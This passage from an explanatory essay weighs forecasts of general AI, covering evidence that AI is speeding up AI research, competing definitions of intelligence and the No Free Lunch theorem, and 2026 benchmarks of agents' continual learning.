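Naam is right about the level, but the growth rate is less clear. In March OpenAI's agents had succeeded at only 23% and 13% of the same two groups of tasks, so success on the longer group nearly tripled in about eight months. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as the models improved. Progress has been greater than the figures suggest if they now delegate harder tasks, and smaller if they have learned which tasks suit the agents.

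### AI that speeds up AI research

The ability to complete longer software tasks would not by itself give a system continual learning. The other argument for short forecasts is that AI may help researchers find the missing methods sooner. If Karpathy is right that those methods are ten years away at the old pace of research, they would be five years away if the pace doubled and stayed there, and a little over three if it tripled. The wait could be shorter still if each new model speeds up work on the next.

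METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of whether AI research is speeding up. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

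The published evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. From October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It roughly estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

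Anthropic's own measures are more dramatic. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February, based on ratings made by its own models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff also told METR the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff had given them with little thought in informal polls.

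Even if the 12-fold speedup is accurate, the company as a whole might move only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long. The unchanged part might include waiting for large experiments to run or deciding which experiments are worth running.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how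 much".

METR also notes that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast. But METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

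The conclusion surprised even people close to the subject. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably have said that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The stronger case for acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

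Evidence from the rest of the industry is weaker. OpenAI tracks frontier progress with an internal version of the same Epoch index and found a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, which is far from a doubling. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while top scores on Epoch's depend more on mathematics. If so, the two companies' figures may both be right, and the acceleration is concentrated in coding. That would be enough to speed up AI research, but it would not show that AI is improving twice as fast at everything else. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August. Kavukcuoglu has also said that AI is helping to build better AI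 and is behind the recent improvement in Google's models, but he did not give a measure.

The important question about the missing methods is who comes up with the ideas for them. OpenAI's researchers now use AI heavily. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would rather lose 40% of their team for three months than lose access to the best coding agents.

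Yet the researchers said people had supplied most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of these ideas. Some who worked on the first stage had developed solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. In routine work, the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 29% of jobs building environments for training and testing models.

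A system that is good at carrying out other people's ideas makes experiments quicker to set up and run. If continual learning needs a new idea, this shortens the search for it, though nobody has measured by how much. If continual learning mainly needs many experiments on ideas that researchers already have, the help could be very large. One OpenAI researcher thought their own judgement about which ideas deserved attention was still better than the models', but was not at all sure this would last.

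Forecasts of full automation differ accordingly. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Earlier, in February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model in which AI research reaches 99% automation around 2032. Even 2032 is several years before the end of Karpathy's decade, and AI would give researchers increasingly capable help until then.

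### The claim that general AI has arrived

Some people think general AI already exists. Agüera y Arcas dates its arrival to the first large language models, and he told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task. A model has to learn a good deal about the world to predict the next word well, and users can then ask it to do an open-ended range of tasks. Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

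The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current models already meet a reasonable standard of general intelligence. They said the standard can't require mastery of everything, because no individual person has that. This argument somewhat weakens step 1 of the case for delay, because people also fail in many conditions that are new to them.

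The claim reached a wider public in September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also said AGI had arrived. Both companies profit when people believe this, which is a reason to look for the evidence behind it.

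The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, did so within days. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), dated 10 September, found that neither executive had specified a definition of AGI, a test for it or the level of evidence needed to establish it. The society therefore compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test, and noted that the field has no generally accepted test.

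Astra's results are impressive but uneven. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around the model. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Nobody has directly tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

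The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the executives' statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had then helped formalise and check it. The result suggests what OpenAI may release later, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have found the proof.

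One proposal in the comparison does set a clear threshold. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited the tasks in his answer to Huang. A list like this is harder to satisfy by excelling in one field, but developers can prepare for the tasks once they are public. This is Chollet's objection to judging a system by performance alone.

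Two researchers who worked on AGI before it was fashionable are unconvinced, for reasons that have little to do with scores. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, said that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet. He said it would be far more compact than a person and would learn and reason better despite having read far less.

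## What "any conditions" can mean

Step 1 of the case for a long wait is that general AI must cope with conditions nobody prepared it for. If that means every possible condition, no system can do it. For example, a room might have two doors, one leading to a lifetime's supply of food and the other to a deep pit, with nothing to show which is which. A second room looks identical but has the food and the pit swapped. Anyone inside must either guess or choose the same door in both rooms, so no strategy guarantees survival in both, and more intelligence wouldn't help.

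So Step 1 must mean something weaker. Researchers have proposed definitions of intelligence that specify which conditions count and how well a system has to do in them, and some fit the argument much better than others.

### Scoring a system on every possible environment

The broadest definition comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they set out to measure how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

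Their formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, including those that involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter only allow environments where this total can't exceed 1.
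- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum Σ of all these weighted rewards.

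There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an intelligence test, 10 is considered the intelligent way to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, even though a longer formula produces the same four numbers and continues with 58.

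Under this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. It plays superbly in one environment, which has a small weight, and is useless in the rest. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher, because it learns something in almost every environment.

So even a definition that covers every computable environment does not require success in all of them. It gives each agent a score, and no agent can get a perfect one. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience so far and favours the simpler ones. AIXI would still fall into one of the two pits. Legg and Hutter make a similar point with a game. Answering "yes" wins a $10 note in each of the first 12 rounds, but gets the player shot in the 13th. A player not intelligent enough to notice the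 pattern might survive, but Legg and Hutter judge intelligence by whether an action was likely to succeed given what the agent knew.

No program can calculate K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes it difficult to turn the definition into a test. K also depends on the language the programs are written in, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they had no complete solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their aim of judging decisions across many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor.

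The bigger difficulty for step 1 is that people may not score very well. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is set up to process information from the senses, which makes it "quite specialised", and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might be comparable to people. If so, a high score is not what most forecasters mean by general AI.

### Adapting with limited knowledge and resources

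Pei Wang, an AI researcher, included limits in his 1995 definition of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter quote. He defined it as the ability to adapt to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources", meaning that the system doesn't know enough to be certain of the right answer and can't work through every possibility before it has to act.

Legg and Hutter object to the part about resources, arguing that it adds nothing if every real system has limited resources. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they say, it would be odd to deny that machines using it were intelligent. They also say that nobody would rate a rat with human abilities above a human because its brain was smaller. Their own measure gives higher scores to agents that learn from little data, since slow learners miss out on rewards, but it ignores how much computing an agent uses.

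That may be reasonable in a definition of intelligence, but step 1 is about coping in practice. A driver who meets an unfamiliar hazard may have two seconds to respond, so an answer that takes an hour to compute would come too late.

François Chollet's definition also concerns what a system needs in order to learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from what it starts with and what it experiences. His definition has four terms besides skill:

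- The scope is the range of tasks on which to judge the system.
- Priors are what the system has before it begins, such as knowledge that evolution or an engineer put there.
- Experience is the practice or data it gets.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test go beyond those in practice.

Leaving out the details, the measure has this form:

intelligence ≈ average over the scope of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

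Suppose two systems with the same priors become equally good at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after five million. The first is more intelligent by this definition, even though it plays no better than the second.

Chollet included priors and experience because developers can use either to raise a program's skill without making it better at handling new situations. A program could store an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with a good response, and look up the nearest match for each new one. With enough data it would play very well, but it would have no useful response to a situation unlike any it had stored. He thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were similar. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beaten top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and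 within days of its public release, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

He also distinguishes degrees of generalisation, which help make step 1 more precise. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar kind, such as recognising cats in new photographs. Broad generalisation means handling situations the developers could not have foreseen, but within one area of activity. His examples include a car that can drive anywhere and a robot that passes Wozniak's coffee test. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks in unfamiliar areas, and he thought only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, could do this. He uses "generality" for the human range of extreme generalisation, and does not consider universality a reasonable goal for AI.

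*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency but grants that learning efficiently is one sign of it. Chollet himself presents his definition as useful rather than as the only correct one. The definition is also hard to apply to language models because their training data is so broad. Chollet designed his ARC tests to limit the advantage this gives them, using puzzles that need very little prior knowledge.

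### Why no learner is best at everything

The No Free Lunch theorem is the usual mathematical argument against general intelligence. Roughly, the theorem is that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. A very small example is enough to prove it.

Suppose there are three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, and each is either safe or poisonous. Two learners find out whether A and B are safe, then have to predict C. One always predicts that C is like B, and the other always predicts the opposite. The table lists all eight possible combinations. In an "even" world, all eight are equally likely. In a "regular" world, the three kinds tend to be all safe or all poisonous.

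| A | B | C | "C is like B" | "C is unlike B" | Even world | Regular world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
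| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In the even world, each learner is right in four cases out of eight, and no other rule can do better. Whatever the learner has seen of A and B, two equally likely possibilities remain, one with C safe and one with C poisonous. The odds are worse with more than two labels. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of the theorem in which the average error with k labels is (k − 1)/k, which is 90% for ten labels.

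The two learners no longer tie in the regular world, where "all safe" and "all poisonous", the simplest possibilities to describe, are each three times as likely as any other. The learner that expects C to be like B is right two thirds of the time and its rival one third. But this advantage depends on the world. If the two simplest possibilities never occurred and the other six were equally likely, the same learner would be right only a third of the time.

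So the theorem matters for AI only if real problems resemble the even world, and there is good reason to think they don't. Among all binary strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Nearly all possible data is therefore noise. Yet ordinary text files shrink by half or more when compressed, which would almost never happen to a random string. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes the related point that preferring simple answers gains nothing on average over all problems, but can do much better than chance if the real ones are less than maximally complex.

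Legg and Hutter give much the same reply to critics who cite the theorem against universal intelligence. Their measure does not treat all environments as equally likely, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

A practical learner can find only the kinds of regularity it is predisposed to find, so no one system could learn everything that has a regularity in it. The output of a modern cipher, for example, has a regularity because a short program produces it. But the output looks like noise to anyone without the key, and no person or neural network would find the regularity in any reasonable time.

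Chollet draws the lesson from the theorem that people learn quickly because they begin with good assumptions. Developmental psychologists think these include basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. Such assumptions often still hold when a more specific pattern breaks down. When a bridge closes, a driver can't take the usual route, but roads still connect places and other drivers still want to get home, so the driver knows enough to start looking for another way.

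"Conditions nobody prepared it for" can't mean the system has had no preparation at all, because without any assumptions it would do no better than chance. Step 1 can require only that general preparation be enough when specific preparation is missing.

### The case for giving up on generality

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should abandon generality as a goal. People who call human intelligence general usually mean that an educated adult can do many things, or that humans can specialise in anything. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans define the range of tasks by what they can do, then call themselves general for covering it.

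Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but it's not hard to write a program that plays far better, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution made people good at seeing and moving, which were essential for survival. These abilities feel easy to us, but engineers find them hard to reproduce. Many animals can do things people can't, such as navigate by echoes.

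Chollet lists other examples. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest possible methods, which is always going next to the farthest unvisited point. People can also solve shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but they effectively can't solve them in four.

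Their second argument is that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each falls towards zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at those. They point to AlphaFold, a program designed solely to predict the shapes of proteins, which made a dramatic advance on that problem. They conclude that the same AI should not fold both our proteins and our laundry.

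They then say that any goal for the field must be feasible and consistent with its own claim to be general, and that researchers must be able to measure progress towards it. They think Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible, because no finite system could perform well across all computable environments. In their view, Chollet's isn't consistent with its claim to be general, because he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and researchers can't measure progress towards OpenAI's, because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing.

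Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't. They measure progress by how fast the system acquires new skills.

The energy argument holds for a system that prepares for every task in advance. It is much weaker for one that learns each task when it comes up, because it never has to divide its energy among infinitely many tasks. Such a system would also need less energy to learn later tasks if they had something in common with earlier ones. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help in such cases, but point out that it can do harm when the tasks conflict.

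AlphaFold is good evidence that specialists can win, but general-purpose models have since done well in fields where one might have expected a specialist to lead. An advanced version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Gemini also writes code and answers everyday questions. Goldfeder and colleagues' possible answer is that many large models send each query to a specialised part of the network and so succeed through internal specialisation. But if a general model counts as specialised whenever it wins, it is hard to say what result would count against their claim.

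The definition of SAI is also incomplete, because it depends on usefulness and Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Someone still has to choose the tasks on which to measure speed of adaptation, and the choice can affect the result, since a system may adapt quickly to new programming languages but slowly to new kitchens.

Dropping the word "general" doesn't bring the goal any closer either. A system that learned everything people learn, as fast and as well as they do, would count as general AI under many definitions but not as SAI, which has to exceed people at every human task. A supporter of SAI can therefore reject step 1 as worded and still expect SAI to take a long time.

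### General or universal?

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. As The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports, he argued that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, where he said humans lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies. But he described the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can carry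 out any computation if it has enough time and memory. On chess, he found it more remarkable that humans had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, posted that Hassabis was right.

LeCun then narrowed his complaint, objecting to "the use of 'general' to mean 'human level'" because humans are extremely specialised (Crypto India Magazine, *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*). In their 2026 paper, he and his co-authors deny that they confused the two ideas. They say humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they don't consider obvious, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own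 blind spots.

Hassabis's argument from Turing machines proves less than he needs. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody thinks that makes it generally intelligent. A machine that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one. The phrase "given enough time and memory (and data)" also leaves out how much of each a learner needs, which is how people judge adaptability. For example, if a rule depends on 40 yes-or-no questions and has no pattern, a learner could master it by seeing all 1.1 trillion combinations of answers, but at one a second that would take about 35,000 years.

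The reply from LeCun and his co-authors also proves less than it seems to. Almost all possible problems are noise, so every system fails at almost all of them, and those failures aren't evidence of specifically human limits. People's trouble with longest routes and four dimensions is better evidence, because those problems have plenty of structure. But people can still write a program to find the route. Chollet says tools and collaboration extend the human range, though he thinks it still falls well short of universality.

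Part of the disagreement is about what a word means. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap dealt with a similar argument about probability. Carnap found that some people used the word for how strongly evidence supports a claim, while others used it for how often something happens in the long run, so each side had been criticising the other's answer to a different question. LeCun and Hassabis can likewise both be right, because LeCun finds the range of human abilities small compared with all possible tasks, while Hassabis finds it huge compared with what evolution required.

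They disagree much less about present systems. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called today's systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI and LeCun repeated his objection to language models. According to The Decoder, LeCun also says that intelligence shows in solving new problems without any prior training. No learner could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because the learner would have no assumptions to work from. LeCun's own account of how a child learns depends on years of watching the world, so he presumably means without training on the problem in question, which is close to what step 1 requires.

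### The reading the argument needs

Carnap thought such definitions could not be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for a purpose. The purpose here is to predict when AI will be able to do what people do, and that rules out several readings of "any conditions":

| What the system must do | Is it possible? | Do people do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed in every environment | No | No |
| Learn anything computable, with unlimited time, memory and data | At most in principle | Not in a lifetime |
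| Handle surprises within one activity, such as driving | Yes | Mostly |
| Learn new kinds of task across the human range, about as fast as people | Yes | Yes, between them |
| Learn every human task better than people do, and useful tasks beyond | Unknown | No |

The case for a long wait depends on the third and fourth rows. Brooks's lower bound from driverless cars concerns one activity, so it depends only on the third. The wider argument, that AI must learn on the job as an employee does, depends on the fourth. People can do both, so the impossibility results don't refute step 1. Those results don't support a long wait either. The world contains more situations than anyone could list, but people face the same world with finite brains.

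The words "between them" in the table matter because no individual learns every human task, and most professions take years to learn. A fair test would be to give the AI similar preparation and then see how it handles what the preparation left out. The AI should also be allowed to get help, as people are. When a trainee nurse looks up an unfamiliar drug or asks a colleague about it, nobody considers that a failure to adapt. A system that could recognise when it needed help, and get it, would satisfy much of step 1. The grader in Karpathy's story couldn't do this, and it gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh".

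It also matters who does the adapting. Chollet distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers, and notes that the distinction disappears if the developers count as part of the system. Suppose a company collects its model's failures and releases a retrained version every month. The model itself may not adapt at all, but the company and model together do, and monthly updates are frequent enough for many customers.

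This works best for problems that many customers share. It does little for a problem that lasts only seconds or affects only one customer. Karpathy had the second kind of problem with nanochat, where the models kept making mistakes with a routine he had written for it. A developer would have little reason to retrain a model for that one routine, so the model would have to learn it on the job.

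## Whether today's systems can learn what they were not trained for

A coding agent that had to learn Karpathy's routine on the job could keep what it learned in its weights or somewhere outside them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on sequences of related professional assignments, puts this in one line:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the system keeps outside them, such as notes and past conversation, and e is its latest experience. U is the learning procedure, which turns the old weights and state into new ones. A system with frozen weights can therefore still learn, as long as s changes. There are four main ways of doing this:

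| Method | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The text in the model's input | Until the session ends or the input is full |
| Notes and compacted context | Files or summaries outside the model | As long as the system keeps them |
| Test-time training | The weights, or a small addition to them | Usually until the task is over |
| Continual weight updates | The weights | Until later training overwrites it |

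None of these is continual learning by itself. Later work also has to benefit from the change, and earlier skills have to survive it.

### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Patel moved his forecasts later because today's systems lack such learning, as he explained in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts, find clips and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, which ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, and he had no way to give a model the same experience.

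Patel compared AI models' inability to learn on the job to teaching the saxophone through a series of students. Each student has to leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel concluded that more training data would not turn models into real employees unless they could also learn on the job. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

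Patel noticed that a model did improve within a session. When they wrote an essay together, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote those, its suggestions became good. By the end of the session, it had lost that understanding of his style. Coding agents try to avoid this by compacting, or replacing a long history with a summary. But Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

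*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) adds an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. This overlooks that a model that can use spreadsheets earns money now, so a company may pay for the practice even if it expects on-the-job learning in two years.

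Others doubt that continual learning is a bottleneck. *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* argues that it doesn't matter for the path AI is currently on. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that very long inputs might be enough. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of useful text a day, an input of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of it, by which time a human newcomer would know the job well. An input of one million tokens would hold about a month.

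This works only if the important experience takes the form of text and the model makes good use of text it saw 400 days ago. Patel's saxophone example is about the first condition, and researchers have begun to test the second.

### How much systems gain from experience

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models on ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of these abilities.

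| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| All ten abilities | 27% | 57% |

The memory tests include recalling yesterday's conversation and continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, a small part of the reasoning section. In this test, the system must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards when told only whether each choice was right.

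Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long inputs a "contortion" in which working memory makes up for missing long-term memory. They say this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. They also warn against relying on the total score, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory would still have a form of amnesia.

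Tests from 2026 measure what happens when an agent keeps its experience. Their tasks are different, so their results can't update the earlier score, but they show that a score of zero no longer fairly describes complete systems.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of problems with something hidden in common. For example, an agent must answer 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering what the names mean. Halfway through, the names change and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

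They ran each agent once with its history and once with a fresh start for every problem. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the history delivered:

gain = (score with history − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The following are averages over six fields, including disease forecasting, poker and software:

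| What the agent keeps | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its full history in the input | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| A history compacted by a coding agent | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| A notepad that it edits itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Memories retrieved by a separate program, Mem0 | – | 20.2% |

Keeping everything worked about as well as any more elaborate method, and usually better. This counts against the idea that notes can replace long inputs, because the model has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter. But even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong. In a task that involved comparing medical studies, they learned almost nothing, and chance correlations seemed to mislead them.

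A more capable model was not necessarily a better learner. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% with its full history, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, although the margins of error overlap.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for machine-learning research. Five agents worked through series of related problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from earlier problems, while the other started afresh. After a quarter of the time, the experienced copies led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points, and the experienced copy was still ahead for only two of the five agents.

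Experience helped the agents get started but seldom led to a better final answer. With it, Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner, nearly a third of the time available. Qin and colleagues also gave agents relevant written lessons, lessons shuffled between tasks, or no lessons. Relevant lessons changed where the agents began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve the final result. These problems may have been too short for experience to matter more, if agents without it could catch up within half an hour. Most of the comparisons also come from a single pair of runs.

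*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on longer work. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments in the same job, and an agent has to pass one before it gets the next. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, repairs it, checks the security of the result and writes a notice for customers, using earlier findings at every stage. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise failed work once after feedback, and finishing all five in 28 of the 120 tasks.

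That sounds like a severe failure of learning, but the scoring is strict. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must satisfy all of them. If it met each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 76% of assignments even if its memory were perfect. The agent also fails every assignment it never reaches. Counting only the tasks in which it got that far, Opus 5 passed these shares:

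| Assignment | Passed by Opus 5, of those reached |
|---|---|
| First | 86% |
| Second | 66% |
| Third | 69% |
| Fourth | 85% |
| Fifth | 70% |

Its performance did not fall sharply as the tasks went on, though the tasks that lasted longest may have been the easier ones. The exam did not include agents that forget everything for comparison, so its results can't be used to separate poor learning from ordinary errors. The harness, the software around the model, made a large difference. The same six models passed 28% of assignments in one harness and 17% in another.

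None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, and all of them left the models' weights unchanged. The results support Patel's claim that current systems learn poorly from experience, but they don't show how well a system would do if its weights could change.

### Learning by changing the weights

In test-time training, a system trains briefly on the task in front of it. Given a puzzle with four worked examples, the system can hide one, adjust its weights until it predicts that example from the other three, and then repeat the process with a different one hidden. Rotating or recolouring the examples gives it more practice. It then attempts the real question. A team called the ARChitects used this method to score 53.5% on the first version of Chollet's ARC puzzles, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026).

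The method needs something to practise on, such as the examples and correct answers that come with a puzzle. Karpathy's program came with neither. If the practice rewards a mistake, the system learns to make it. The system also usually discards its new weights after each task, so it starts the next puzzle with the original ones.

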